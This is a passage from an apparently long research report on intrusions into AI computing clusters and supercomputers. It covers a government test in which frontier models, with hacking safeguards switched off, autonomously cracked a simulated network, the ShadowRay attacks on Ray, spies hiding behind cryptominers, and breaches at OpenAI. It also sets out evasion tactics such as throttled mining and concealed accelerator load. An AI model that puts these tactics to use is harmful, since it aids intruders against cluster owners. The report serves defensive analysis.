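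The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

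The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out:

- The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts.
- A wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal systems that they should have had to break into first.
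- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services.

An AI cluster in the cloud is a rather different target. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Diario TI reports that the institute regards the results as a lower bound, because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve on them.

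Even so, a price in the hundreds of dollars makes more targets worth searching. Suppose a skilled person needs two weeks and $10,000 to search a network, and one network in 200 holds something a government wants. Each useful find then costs $2 million, but at $168 a network it would cost $33,600. Only the $168 is a real figure, and it leaves out the cost of getting in, avoiding detection and interpreting the results. A government that now confines itself to the best-known AI developers could afford to search their suppliers, university partners and smaller rivals as well.

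Easily available expertise would help least on clusters like the ones miners enter today. An open Ray cluster with administrator rights takes little skill to search, and PCPJack already automates much of the search with ordinary scripts. Such expertise matters more on closed networks, which miners rarely reach, so the presence or absence of miners could become an even poorer guide to whether spies are present.

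Public models have safeguards, and their makers can close a suspicious account. Haigh expects the same ability to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 2027. Attackers have already begun to use AI for simpler work. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and had the same abilities as ordinary attackers, but they were faster, more persistent and cheaper.

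Lower costs will help miners and thieves too, so the share of intrusions that are quiet won't necessarily increase. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. AI could also make spies easier to catch. Haigh thinks defenders could detect attacks by the newest models if they react in time, and an agent that tries hundreds of approaches in 15 hours may set off more alarms than a patient human.

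## Break-ins at Ray clusters, 2023 to 2026

The best documented intrusions into real AI clusters are two campaigns against clusters that run Ray. Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors programs as they run, named the first campaign ShadowRay in March 2024 and the second ShadowRay 2.0 in November 2025. Cryptocurrency mining was the most visible activity in both, but the intruders could also read models, data and passwords.

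### A flaw that its makers call a feature

In late 2023, outside researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, catalogued as CVE-2023-48022 and rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, was that Ray accepted unauthenticated jobs from anyone who could reach its dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster. Anyscale argued that this was not a flaw because Ray is meant to run on a closed network. According to Oligo Security, Anyscale accepted that Ray should eventually have authentication but postponed the change because it was complex and might break existing programs.

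Anyscale's position is reasonable for a cluster that only its owner can reach, but many clusters were open to the internet. This was partly because popular setup templates and Ray's own Kubernetes guide made the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network connections. Oligo's researchers found that the industry experts they spoke to about the problem didn't know the job service existed.

The dispute also made the danger harder to notice. Many vulnerability scanners ignore disputed flaws, and Google's open-source vulnerability database had no entry for this one when Oligo looked. An owner could scan a cluster, get a clean result and leave the dashboard open. There was also no patched version to install. GitLab's vulnerability database now has a later Ray entry that recommends turning on Ray's optional access tokens.

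### The first campaign

Oligo published its findings on 26 March 2024, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. The affected organizations included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities. Most of the clusters Oligo identified already had a miner or a reverse shell.

The oldest reverse shell that Oligo Security found dates from 5 September 2023, before the flaw was public. The first miner its researchers noticed dates from 21 February 2024, 169 days later. The two may come from different clusters, so the dates don't prove that one intruder waited that long before mining. Earlier miners may also have run without leaving a trace. Still, the earliest surviving evidence is of access, and somebody could have used that access for months without mining.

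MITRE dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The only source for its entry is Oligo's report, which was published in March 2024, so the end date is when the published observations end. The intrusions may well have continued. Oligo wrote at the time that some companies were still vulnerable, and it later found evidence that the second campaign could have begun in September 2024.

### Miners at 60% and miners at full load

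In the second campaign, the attackers' software counted a cluster's processors and accelerators and requested 60% of them from Ray. Underhill (2025) explains in *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* that the attackers wanted to earn as much as possible without alarming administrators who watch for spikes in usage.

A limit of this kind restricts how many processors the miner uses, but not the load on each one. On one cluster of more than a thousand machines, Lumelsky and Elbaz found 60% of the cluster running at 100%. An administrator who checked only the average could have concluded that the cluster had spare capacity, while a check of individual machines would have shown many at their limit.

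The miner could also delay the owner's work. If it has claimed 600 of a cluster's 1,000 processors, a researcher's job that needs 500 has to wait, because Ray counts only 400 as free. The researcher would probably blame a colleague's long job before suspecting an intruder.

Mining on accelerators was easier to hide. On a cluster of NVIDIA A100s, which cost $3 to $4 an hour each to rent, the attackers' processes held 23.9 gigabytes of accelerator memory while Ray's dashboard showed the accelerators at 0% use. The dashboard apparently missed the load because the miner ran as a separate program started by a Ray job. An administrator could have found the miner by measuring the hardware directly or by checking why seemingly idle accelerators had so much memory in use. The attackers also encrypted the miner's traffic, so it looked like ordinary web traffic.

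Other clusters had no such limit and ran at 99% of their processor capacity. Competition between criminals made some of the mining even easier to notice. Several groups were fighting over the same clusters, and the attackers' scripts shut down other programs that used more than 25% of the processor. Those programs could be rivals' miners or the victim's training runs, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the groups often killed their victims' legitimate work. A researcher whose training run keeps dying will look for the cause, even if the dashboard shows nothing unusual. An intruder who only wants to read files has less reason to remove rivals, although the PCPJack worm did remove a rival's tools.

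Mining on a Ray cluster is therefore not always easy to detect. Throttling the miner lowers the detection ratio by an amount that depends on whether the owner monitors averages, individual machines or failed jobs.

### How outsiders found the intruders

The second investigation began when Oligo noticed that some of its customers, who were not among the victims, ran Ray, and decided to look at the flaw again. Its researchers then found the campaign through public material. Neither this investigation nor the first started with a victim's bill.

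The attackers kept their programs in a public repository on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and infected clusters fetched updates from it every 15 minutes. The repository's history let the researchers follow changes to the programs day by day. After GitLab removed the repository on 5 November 2025, the attackers moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened another account within two hours.

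Open dashboards were a second source, listing the jobs that intruders had run, along with the output and error messages. The attackers had been reading the same messages to find out why their scripts failed. The member rankings that mining pools publish were a third source. In 2024, Oligo Security found one attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 in a pool. In 2025, the attackers reached first place among more than 100 miners in another.

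An intruder who kept the tools private and didn't mine cryptocurrency would have left no trace in a public code repository or a mining pool. The cluster's job history might contain one unfamiliar job. If that job opened a reverse shell, the history would show that it did, but not necessarily what the intruder did with the shell. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw one shell that had been open for 22 hours.

A spy could have learned a great deal without running a job, just by looking at other people's dashboards as Oligo's researchers did. In the first campaign, the intruders ran a command that printed the machine's password hashes, which are scrambled forms of the passwords. A later visitor who could read that job's output could have copied the hashes. The only trace might have been an entry in a log of web connections, if the owner kept one.

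Antivirus software also makes miners somewhat easier to detect. On VirusTotal, 28 of 65 security products recognized a miner from the second campaign, though more than half missed it. None of 59 products had flagged a script that intruders used in the first campaign to try to gain administrator rights. Two files from different years are a very small sample, but the difference is in the expected direction, since miners are familiar software.

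The investigations can't show how often owners notice mining, because researchers who look at open clusters find the miners that are still running and miss those that an owner removed on the first day. Some machines had been compromised for at least seven months when Oligo found them, but that doesn't mean a typical miner lasts that long.

### What the intruders took

The evidence of theft is much stronger for passwords than for models.

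| What was at risk | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Password hashes, first campaign | Job histories show that the command to print them succeeded several times (Oligo Security) | Almost certainly taken |
| Database credentials, second campaign | The researchers report that attackers found them in job settings and configuration files and copied them out (Lumelsky and Elbaz) | Probably taken |
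| Cloud keys and other tokens, both campaigns | Researchers found them readable on compromised machines, and attackers in the second campaign searched for Amazon credentials | Exposed, and some probably taken |
| Model weights, second campaign | The files were on machines that the attackers controlled | Exposed |
| 240 GB of code, models and datasets, second campaign | The files were on a network drive that a compromised server could reach | Exposed |

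Some later summaries don't make this distinction. Wiz lists source code, proprietary models and datasets among what the attackers exfiltrated, but Lumelsky and Elbaz write only that the attackers "could steal" the models. They had good reason to publish any proof of a stolen model, which would have been bigger news than another cryptominer and better advertising for Oligo's product. That they published none suggests they had none, but they were working mainly from dashboards and repositories, where a copied file may leave no trace. An owner's network logs would be better evidence of whether a model was copied.

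An intruder could have copied all 240 GB during the 22-hour reverse shell session mentioned above at about 24 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. The files were in a compressed archive, and Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say who made it. It could have been the company, for a backup, or a thief, before taking the files. They also say that the archive would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because compression would have had to shrink the files more than 4,000-fold.

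It is unclear whether the miners would have wanted such files, but another criminal group sought both to mine and to steal data. Morag (2026), in *Threat Alert*, an analysis for the security firm Flare, describes how this group, TeamPCP, attacked open Ray dashboards and other cloud systems in December 2025. Its aims also included ransomware and extortion. Mining seems to have earned it little, but it announced its thefts on Telegram. In January 2026, it claimed a breach of JobsGO, a Vietnamese recruitment site, and published about 2.3 million records of job applicants. Morag doesn't trace that breach to a Ray cluster.

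TeamPCP's main control server also appears in Lumelsky and Elbaz's list of servers that the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers used. The two campaigns may have shared members, or different criminals may have used the same server. If they shared members, at least some of the people mining on Ray clusters also stole data for money. But the public knows about TeamPCP's thefts largely because the group boasted about them, which a thief who planned to use a stolen model privately would have no reason to do.

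### Exposed servers and compromised ones

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that were open to the internet in November 2025. Their charts came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They wrote that some of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised and that some were honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract attackers. They didn't say how large either group was, so the 230,000 is only a count of possible targets.

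TechRadar's *Ray clusters hijacked and turned into crypto miners by shadowy new botnet* and Underhill correctly repeated the figure as a number of exposed servers. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* also described hundreds of thousands of servers as exposed, but it said attackers had used the flaw since March 2024, when Oligo published its first report, although the oldest known reverse shell is from September 2023. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* put the number of infected machines at more than 5,000, a figure that Lumelsky and Elbaz don't give. If that figure is right, an analyst who mistook exposed servers for infected ones would overstate the number of infections about 46-fold.

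News coverage of the first campaign sometimes presented possible harm as actual harm. Oligo Security had written that thousands of companies and servers were exposed to the attack, but VentureBeat reported that the flaw had let attackers exploit the AI workloads of thousands of companies. Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* listed manipulated models among the results, while Oligo had said only that an attacker could tamper with a model.

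Oligo's own figures contributed to some of this confusion. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, which can both be true because a cluster contains many machines. But the same report puts the number of exposed companies in the thousands in one place and in the hundreds in another. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that exposed servers had grown from "a few thousand" to over 230,000, but a caption in their report describes the increase as tenfold, which would imply about 20,000 at the start.

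Large numbers help a security company sell its products, so its estimates of scale deserve more caution than its records of individual jobs. Other catalogues provide little independent confirmation. The OECD monitors news reports of harm from AI, and its *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classifies the first campaign as an incident on the grounds that independent researchers had confirmed the harm. Those researchers were presumably Oligo's, and one headline in the entry mentions thousands of hacked servers. The OECD's monitor, MITRE's catalogue and several news sites all list the campaign, but they may all have relied on Oligo's investigation. If so, capture-recapture would overstate how complete the record is, because it treats overlap between lists as a sign of good coverage.

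### A flaw that reaches Ray through a browser

Anyscale's answer to the first flaw was a closed network, but that didn't protect against a later flaw, CVE-2025-62593. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail*, an entry in the American government's database of software flaws, the later flaw endangered developers who ran Ray and browsed the web with Firefox or Safari. A malicious website or advertisement could make the browser pass commands to Ray. Because the browser was already inside the network, a firewall that blocked outsiders wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw.

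CISA's assessment of this flaw changed within a year. On 28 November 2025, two days after the flaw was published, CISA recorded only a proof of concept (a demonstration that an attack would work) and judged that attackers couldn't easily automate an attack, according to MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025). On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used and gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

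TWCERT/CC's *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報* (2026), a weekly digest from Taiwan's computer emergency response team, confirms the listing of the Ray flaw. CISA added nine flaws that week, including one in MLflow, a tool for tracking machine learning experiments. The digest has no information on who used the Ray flaw, against whom or for what.

The only detailed public account of the Ray flaw's use is Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet*, which describes a network of hijacked devices whose operators carry out denial-of-service attacks and install XMRig. Honeypots run by the security firm Bitsight recorded the operators trying the flaw on 24 November 2025, two days before its official publication and almost nine months before CISA listed it. But the attempts couldn't have worked, because the requests were labelled as coming from a browser, and Ray's one existing defence was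 to block such requests.

The honeypots recorded these attempts because the attackers sent them directly to servers open to the internet. They would not record an attack of the kind NIST describes, because nobody browses the web on a honeypot. Shodan would not list a developer's computer behind a firewall either. A laptop is much less useful for mining cryptocurrency than a cluster of A100s, but it may well contain the company's source code and the developer's passwords.

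## Spying mistaken for mining

An administrator who finds a cryptocurrency miner has an explanation for the slow server, the unfamiliar program and the strange network traffic, and may delete the miner and record the case as mining without looking further. But the explanation may be incomplete, as it was on the Ray clusters where intruders both mined cryptocurrency and took credentials. If a spy was using the same access, the spying goes unrecorded. Better detection of miners wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it happens when the case is labelled, after somebody has already noticed the intrusion.

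Even an investigator who wants to look further may find little evidence. The security firm Group-IB describes a mining campaign whose operators stopped the victim's logging services and tampered with its login records.

### BISMUTH's miners in France and Vietnam

In November 2020, Microsoft reported that BISMUTH, a state-backed espionage group, had put Monero miners on the networks of companies and government institutions in France and Vietnam that July and August.

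The attacks began with emails, each written for a single person at the target organization. One posed as a job application for head of market research. The attackers corresponded with some recipients before persuading them to open an attachment, which installed KerrDown, a program that only BISMUTH uses. The intruders then spent about a month exploring the network before they moved to a server, copied passwords and deleted records of their commands. According to Microsoft, the group installed the mining software after all this and gave it the name of a common virtual machine process. The group then stole more passwords.

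An ordinary miner doesn't need most of these steps, which is how Microsoft could tell that mining wasn't the main purpose. The victims in Vietnam were also plausible targets for espionage, since they included former state-owned companies and organizations that did business with a government agency. KerrDown was probably the best evidence of who was responsible. If the group had used only public tools, investigators would have found it harder to distinguish from criminals. Even so, Microsoft couldn't establish BISMUTH's goals with high confidence, and relied partly on the group's history of espionage.

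The miners earned a little over $1,000 in total. Microsoft thinks they gave the group some extra income and helped hide its spying, because security staff treat mining alerts as a low priority. Microsoft advises owners to check any machine with a miner for more advanced threats. An owner who assumed the break-in began when the miner appeared would search from a date more than a month too late and miss the email that started it.

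The case is good evidence that spies install miners and reasonable evidence that they do so as cover, but Microsoft doesn't describe a victim who dismissed a mining alert and overlooked the spies.

### StripedFly's five years as a miner

The mistake is well documented for StripedFly, partly because Kaspersky, the Russian security firm that made the error, also corrected it. Its 2023 announcement, *StripedFly*, describes malware that had infected over a million victims since at least 2017. According to Zero Day's *Sophisticated StripedFly Spy Platform Masqueraded for Years as Crypto Miner*, Kaspersky's researchers first found the malware on customers' machines in August 2017 and took it for the work of rather unsuccessful criminals. It made about $10 from mining that year and about $500 in 2018.

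In 2022, Kaspersky's software flagged code inside a Windows system process. The code resembled malware from the Equation Group, hackers associated with America's National Security Agency. The infected customers included government agencies and large companies, which Kaspersky didn't consider typical victims of a miner. When the researchers re-examined the malware, they noticed that its makers had encrypted parts of the code but left the text about mining readable.

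The miner turned out to be one module among many. Others collected saved passwords every two hours, took screenshots, recorded sound through the microphone and searched for documents. The Linux version, which is more relevant to AI clusters, could do less, but it still collected the keys users need to log in to other machines and a list of those machines, and it could search for files.

Kaspersky's estimate of a million victims is rough. In a technical report on StripedFly, Kaspersky explains that the figure comes from download counters on a public code-sharing site where the malware could fetch updates. These counters could include the same machine several times, and they would miss machines that got their updates from the makers' own server. The counter for new Windows infections is easier to interpret, and it reached 160,000 between February and June 2022. Whichever figure is closer, the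 wrong label would misclassify a very large number of infected machines, even though it would affect only one entry in a list of malware families.

Kaspersky strongly suspects that the mining module is the main reason StripedFly escaped notice for so long, and that its makers included it as a disguise. The program's readable text supports this, since anyone who examined it would see the mining first. But StripedFly also hid the miner by giving it Chrome's name and icon and concealing its connections to mining pools. It would be strange to hide a decoy, unless the makers wanted it to look like a criminal's attempt to mine undetected.

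The small income is also inconclusive. Kaspersky's researchers took it as a sign of incompetence in 2017, but by 2023 they found it hard to believe that anyone would build such elaborate software for so trivial a purpose.

Nobody outside the group that made StripedFly knows its purpose. An early version shared code and a control server with ThunderCrypt, a ransomware program that infected fewer than 1,000 people. Sergey Lozhkin of Kaspersky speculated to Zero Day that the ransomware might have been meant to destroy evidence if somebody discovered the spying. The makers could also have been state hackers earning money on the side, or criminals who spied for paying clients. StripedFly's resemblance to the Equation Group's tools is weak evidence of who made it because, as Lozhkin points out, hackers imitate each other's code. StripedFly was clearly more than a miner, but it is less clear that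 it was a tool for state espionage.

### When a miner is a useful disguise

Installing a miner is an odd way for a spy to hide, because a spy would otherwise disturb very little. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that owners discover 90% of miners and 10% of quiet intruders. A spy who installs a miner is then much more likely to have the owner find something. The disguise works only if most owners who find the miner look no further.

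This calculation assumes that owners who find the miner either investigate thoroughly and catch the spy or never catch the spy. If 10% of them investigate, the spy's overall chance of being caught is again 10%, with 9% coming from those investigations and 1% from cases in which the owner misses the miner but notices the spy. If more than 10% investigate, the miner makes the spy more likely to be caught. For a clumsier spy, whom owners would catch half the time without a miner, adding one helps as long as fewer than half of the owners who find it investigate.

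Mining is therefore a better disguise for spies who create a lot of noticeable activity than for those who create little. BISMUTH scanned its victims' networks and connected to dozens of machines, so it had much to disguise. An intruder who could copy a model's weights in an afternoon and leave would have little reason to install a miner first.

The miner may sometimes play no part in the discovery of an intrusion. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022) describes hackers who entered an American agency's server in February 2022 through Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. They installed the miner XMRig, moved to other machines, stole passwords and reached the domain controller, which manages logins for the whole network. CISA noticed the intrusion in April, when it reviewed old network traffic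 and found that the agency had exchanged data with an address known for attacks. CISA doesn't mention any alert about the miner or suggest why the hackers were mining.

By the time CISA investigated, the hackers had their own administrator account and remote access through several other machines. If the agency had found XMRig first and only rebuilt that server, it would have removed the miner but the spies would have kept their access. CISA advises organizations that suspect a break-in of this kind to assume the intruders have reached other machines.

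### State-linked hackers who mine for money

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and assume that every miner installed by state-linked hackers is a cover for spying, when some of those hackers may just want the money.

The clearest example is APT41, a Chinese group. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged*, its members stole source code and business information from over 100 victims and also used their intrusions for ransomware and cryptojacking schemes. Nation Thailand's *U.S. accuses China of harboring hackers who targeted video game firms* reports that prosecutors said three of the men hacked thousands of computers at a time to mine cryptocurrency on them. Mining on that scale looks much more like a business than a cover for spying on a few chosen networks. These are allegations from 2020, and the Chinese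 defendants were still fugitives when prosecutors announced the charges.

APT41's links to the state were also hard to prove. The China Project's *DOJ sanctions 5 Chinese hackers operating with 'tacit' state support* (2020) reports that security companies had tracked the group for years without establishing whether it worked for the Chinese Communist Party, partly because some of its victims would not have interested an intelligence service. An investigator who recognized APT41's tools beside a cryptocurrency miner would therefore know which group had broken in without knowing whether a government had wanted the intrusion.

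Earth Lusca, another Chinese group, is harder to classify. Trend Micro considers espionage its main motive but thinks it also wants money, because it has attacked gambling and cryptocurrency companies. *Earth Lusca* (Chen, 2022) shows that the group kept Monero miners in the same online repository as its backdoors. The Record's *Earth Lusca threat actor targets governments and cryptocurrency companies alike* says it is unclear whether the miners were meant to earn money or to mislead investigators.

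Neither a small mining income nor a backdoor is enough to identify a spy, because ordinary criminals often earn little and can install backdoors too. The Hacker News (2022) quotes Trend Micro's researchers as saying that Earth Lusca's mining revenue seemed low, which might suggest that the mining was a disguise. But Elastic's *Fake Installers to Monero* traces a purely financial operation, active since late 2023, to four wallets that had received about 28 Monero coins, or roughly $4,200 at the 2023 price of about $150 a coin. The operators also installed remote-access programs alongside their miners.

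The miner and the spying tools may also belong to different people, as they did in Mandiant's Exchange case. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) warns that hacking groups increasingly share access to their victims, which makes it harder to work out who did what.

More recent cases are also hard to interpret. In June 2025, Kaspersky described a campaign by a group called Librarian Ghouls against hundreds of users in Russia, mainly at industrial companies but also at engineering schools. The group stole passwords and files, then installed the cryptocurrency miner XMRig. Kaspersky calls the group an "APT", short for advanced persistent threat, a term security firms often use for state-backed groups. But Kaspersky names no state sponsor and sees similarities to hacktivists, who attack for political causes. Many of the files the group's script searched for were related to cryptocurrency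 wallets, which suggests that money was at least one motive.

Spies who use stolen computing power for something other than mining, as UNC6508 did with language models, could also be mistaken for ordinary criminals.

### How much wrong labels could change the count

None of these cases is known to have involved an AI cluster, and there are too few of them to estimate how often investigators mistake spies for miners. They are also a biased sample. Spies who haven't been identified are still recorded as miners, which makes the error look rarer than it is. Security firms also have much more reason to publish a case of a spy posing as a miner than a second look that found only a miner, which has the opposite effect.

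Even a low error rate could matter because there are so many mining cases. Suppose again that the record holds 95 mining cases and 5 quiet ones. If 5% of the mining cases also involved a spy, the number of intrusions with a quiet purpose would be about ten, twice what the record shows.

The effect on the estimated total would be much smaller. As in the earlier example, the five cases labelled as quiet represent about 50 intrusions. The five hidden behind miners represent only five or six, because owners discover 90% of intrusions that involve a miner. Correcting the labels would therefore raise the estimated number of spies from about 50 to about 55. With these numbers, unequal detection accounts for far more of the uncounted spies than wrong labels do. Labels would matter more if the two detection probabilities were closer together.

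A cloud provider could measure the error rate by choosing past mining cases at random and investigating each one thoroughly, though the logs for older cases may be gone. Selecting new cases as they arrive would be better, because the provider could copy the disks and logs before anyone deletes the miner. If 300 such cases revealed no spies, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1%. Collecting 300 cases from AI clusters might take years, but 30 with no spies would put the bound at about 10%. Both bounds assume that the investigators would recognize a spy.

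## Quiet intrusions at computing centres and AI companies

Observers can also wrongly attribute an intrusion to mining when nobody has found a miner. In May 2020, supercomputing centres in Germany, Britain and elsewhere took machines offline after discovering intruders, and the technology site ZDNet reported that hackers had broken into supercomputers across Europe to mine cryptocurrency. That was true of some machines, but on others investigators found no miner and couldn't establish what the intruders wanted.

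Academic supercomputers are a reasonable stand-in for AI clusters. Each consists of many Linux computers that share storage and a scheduler, and researchers log in from outside with SSH, a program for controlling a computer remotely.

### Three campaigns against supercomputers

EGI (2020), a federation of European research computing centres, announced that intruders had targeted several supercomputers, and that cryptocurrency-mining malware was present "in some instances". Its security team described two incidents, which Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) compares. In one, the compromised machines contacted a mining pool. In the other, the intruders installed one program that gave them administrator rights and another that removed their traces from the logs.

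The attackers also tried to hide the miners. According to the security company Duo, EGI's team found a malicious module in the core of the operating system, and at least one miner ran only at night.

*A Wild Kobalos Appears* (Léveillé and Sanmillan, 2021), a report for the security firm ESET, adds a third campaign. Organizations that handled the break-ins, including the physics laboratory CERN's computer security team, confirmed three different attacks on supercomputers between late 2019 and mid-2020. The first used a backdoor called Kobalos, and the second mined cryptocurrency. The third was the most widespread, but nobody identified a payload, the part of an attack that carries out the attacker's goal.

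Investigators could link only one of the three campaigns to mining, and it wasn't the largest. But the campaigns may be connected. Léveillé and Sanmillan note that some of the internet addresses behind them overlap, although the methods and levels of skill differed. Cado Security found that the miners' pool server had shared a security certificate with a server in China that was involved in both of EGI's incidents. If one group was behind both incidents, the intruders who installed no miner may have been preparing to mine when the shutdowns interrupted them.

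News coverage made cryptocurrency mining look more common than the investigations did. The University of Edinburgh, which runs the national supercomputer ARCHER, said reports linking its break-in to mining were incorrect. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) includes that denial, but an analyst who sorted cases by headline would still have counted ARCHER as a mining case.

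Dieter Kranzlmüller, director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich, called the mining theory an unproven hypothesis. In *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), an interview the centre published, he said that staff would notice at once if power consumption suddenly rose or if large amounts of data left without prior arrangement. This is fairly good evidence against heavy mining or bulk copying at the centre, but much weaker evidence against the theft of passwords or source code. He also placed the first hacks at the beginning of the year. They became widely known in mid-May, so some intruders may have had months of access.

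### How Bath found its intruders

The fullest account of a single centre is *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), a talk by the academic who led the University of Bath's response. Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 3,000 processor cores and 400 users. Its staff heard about the attacks from other centres, having noticed no slow machine or strange program themselves.

The Jülich centre in Germany warned the German branch of Cray, a supercomputer manufacturer, which warned the British branch, which warned Edinburgh. An email about ARCHER's problems reached Balena's administrator late on 11 May, forwarded under a vague subject line. On the evening of 12 May, the administrator saw no sign that anybody had gained full control of Balena, but by the afternoon of 13 May believed that somebody had. The university later treated the cluster as having been under attack since 3 May,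 which means the intruders had about ten days before the administrator reached that conclusion.

That night, other British centres circulated the names and digital fingerprints of the intruders' two files. The fingerprints were of limited use because the intruders seemed to have compiled their programs separately on each victim's machine, which changes the fingerprint. Davenport told the team to ignore the fingerprints and look for the names, since one of the files had no legitimate reason to exist. A centre that wasn't on the right mailing lists would have had neither the names nor the fingerprints. Even at Bath, a spam filter caught the incident team's emails.

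Davenport wrote at the time that there was no evidence "either way" on whether the intruders had taken anything. The team never learned how the intruders had gained administrator rights. When Balena went back into service on 22 May, nobody knew whether the vulnerability had been closed. Davenport reported in June 2026 that the method was still unknown outside classified circles. Davenport and others at Bath suspected that the mining found elsewhere was camouflage. The BISMUTH and StripedFly cases show that this is possible, but Davenport gives no direct evidence.

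Poor records may explain much of the uncertainty about what the intruders wanted. Léveillé and Sanmillan report that most of the supercomputing victims were badly prepared for a forensic investigation, particularly for tracing who had done what. "No known purpose" therefore covers both intruders who did nothing further and those whose later actions left no surviving evidence.

### Searching the whole internet for Kobalos

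Researchers found the Kobalos backdoor on other victims' machines without waiting for the owners to notice it. In the version they saw most often, the intruders had replaced the server's SSH program with a modified copy that worked normally for ordinary users but opened the backdoor when someone connected from one particular port number. Infected servers reacted distinctively to connections from that port, so the researchers tried connecting from it to servers across the internet and notified the owners of those that reacted this way.

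The scan found supercomputers, university networks, a large Asian internet provider and a North American security company. One of the supercomputers had 512 gigabytes of memory and almost a petabyte of storage. The earliest activity a victim could confirm was in late 2019, and the group remained active throughout 2020. ESET (2021) published its findings in February 2021, more than a year after that earliest confirmed activity.

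Nobody established what the group wanted. Kobalos lets its operators read and write files, run commands and pass connections from one infected server to another. These functions would suit espionage, theft or cryptocurrency mining. The only other malware administrators found was a program that recorded users' passwords as they logged in to other machines. The intruders had forged the dates on the files they replaced, and investigators found no history of their commands. ESET had no recordings of the operators' network traffic, and no one could connect Kobalos to mining.

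The scan is unusually useful because it counted a quiet intrusion without relying on victims to detect it. It found on the order of tens of infected machines. Léveillé and Sanmillan contrast this with Ebury, another backdoor and password stealer for Linux servers, which infected tens of thousands. This is some evidence against the idea that skilled, quiet intruders have compromised a huge number of servers. But the scan would have missed infected servers behind a firewall and any version of the backdoor that contacted its operators instead of waiting for a connection. Each new backdoor also needs its own test, which researchers can design only after they have found a copy of the backdoor.

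### Two attacks on OpenAI

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI knew about the intrusion and kept it from the public. According to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of a New York Times report, the intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The theft still fits RAND's warning that valuable methods can leak through conversation.

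Executives told the staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not inform the police or the FBI. They decided not to announce it publicly because nobody had stolen information about customers or partners. They also believed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The article doesn't report what evidence they had for this, how they discovered the intrusion or how long it had lasted.

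The public learned of the breach at OpenAI about 15 months later, because two people familiar with it spoke anonymously to a newspaper. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, had also alluded to it on a podcast. After the breach, he had warned OpenAI's board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI had found the intrusion, but it would have stayed out of the record if nobody had talked. Similar cases at other developers would stay out of the record too if their staff were more discreet.

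The second attack, in May 2024, failed. *Artificial Sweetener*, a report by the email security company Proofpoint, describes emails to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization. The sender posed as a user who needed help with an AI tool and attached a file that would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. Proofpoint thought the sender was probably after unpublished information about generative AI, but couldn't tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence.

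OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) described an email campaign against OpenAI employees by a suspected China-based group. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside tip. When it contacted the employees, it found that its filters had already blocked the emails sent to their work accounts. The group had also emailed personal accounts, where an employer's filters don't apply.

This case doesn't belong in a count of intrusions, because nobody is known to have got in. But it shows that somebody with a likely interest in AI secrets chose a handful of people at one developer and wrote to them directly, which no decoy server would have recorded.

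### The LiteLLM package

A thief can also be noticed by accident, as happened with LiteLLM, the gateway software that featured in attacks on decoy servers. At 10:52 UTC on 24 March 2026, somebody published a malicious version, 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages. FutureSearch, the company that first reported it to PyPI, explains what it did in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

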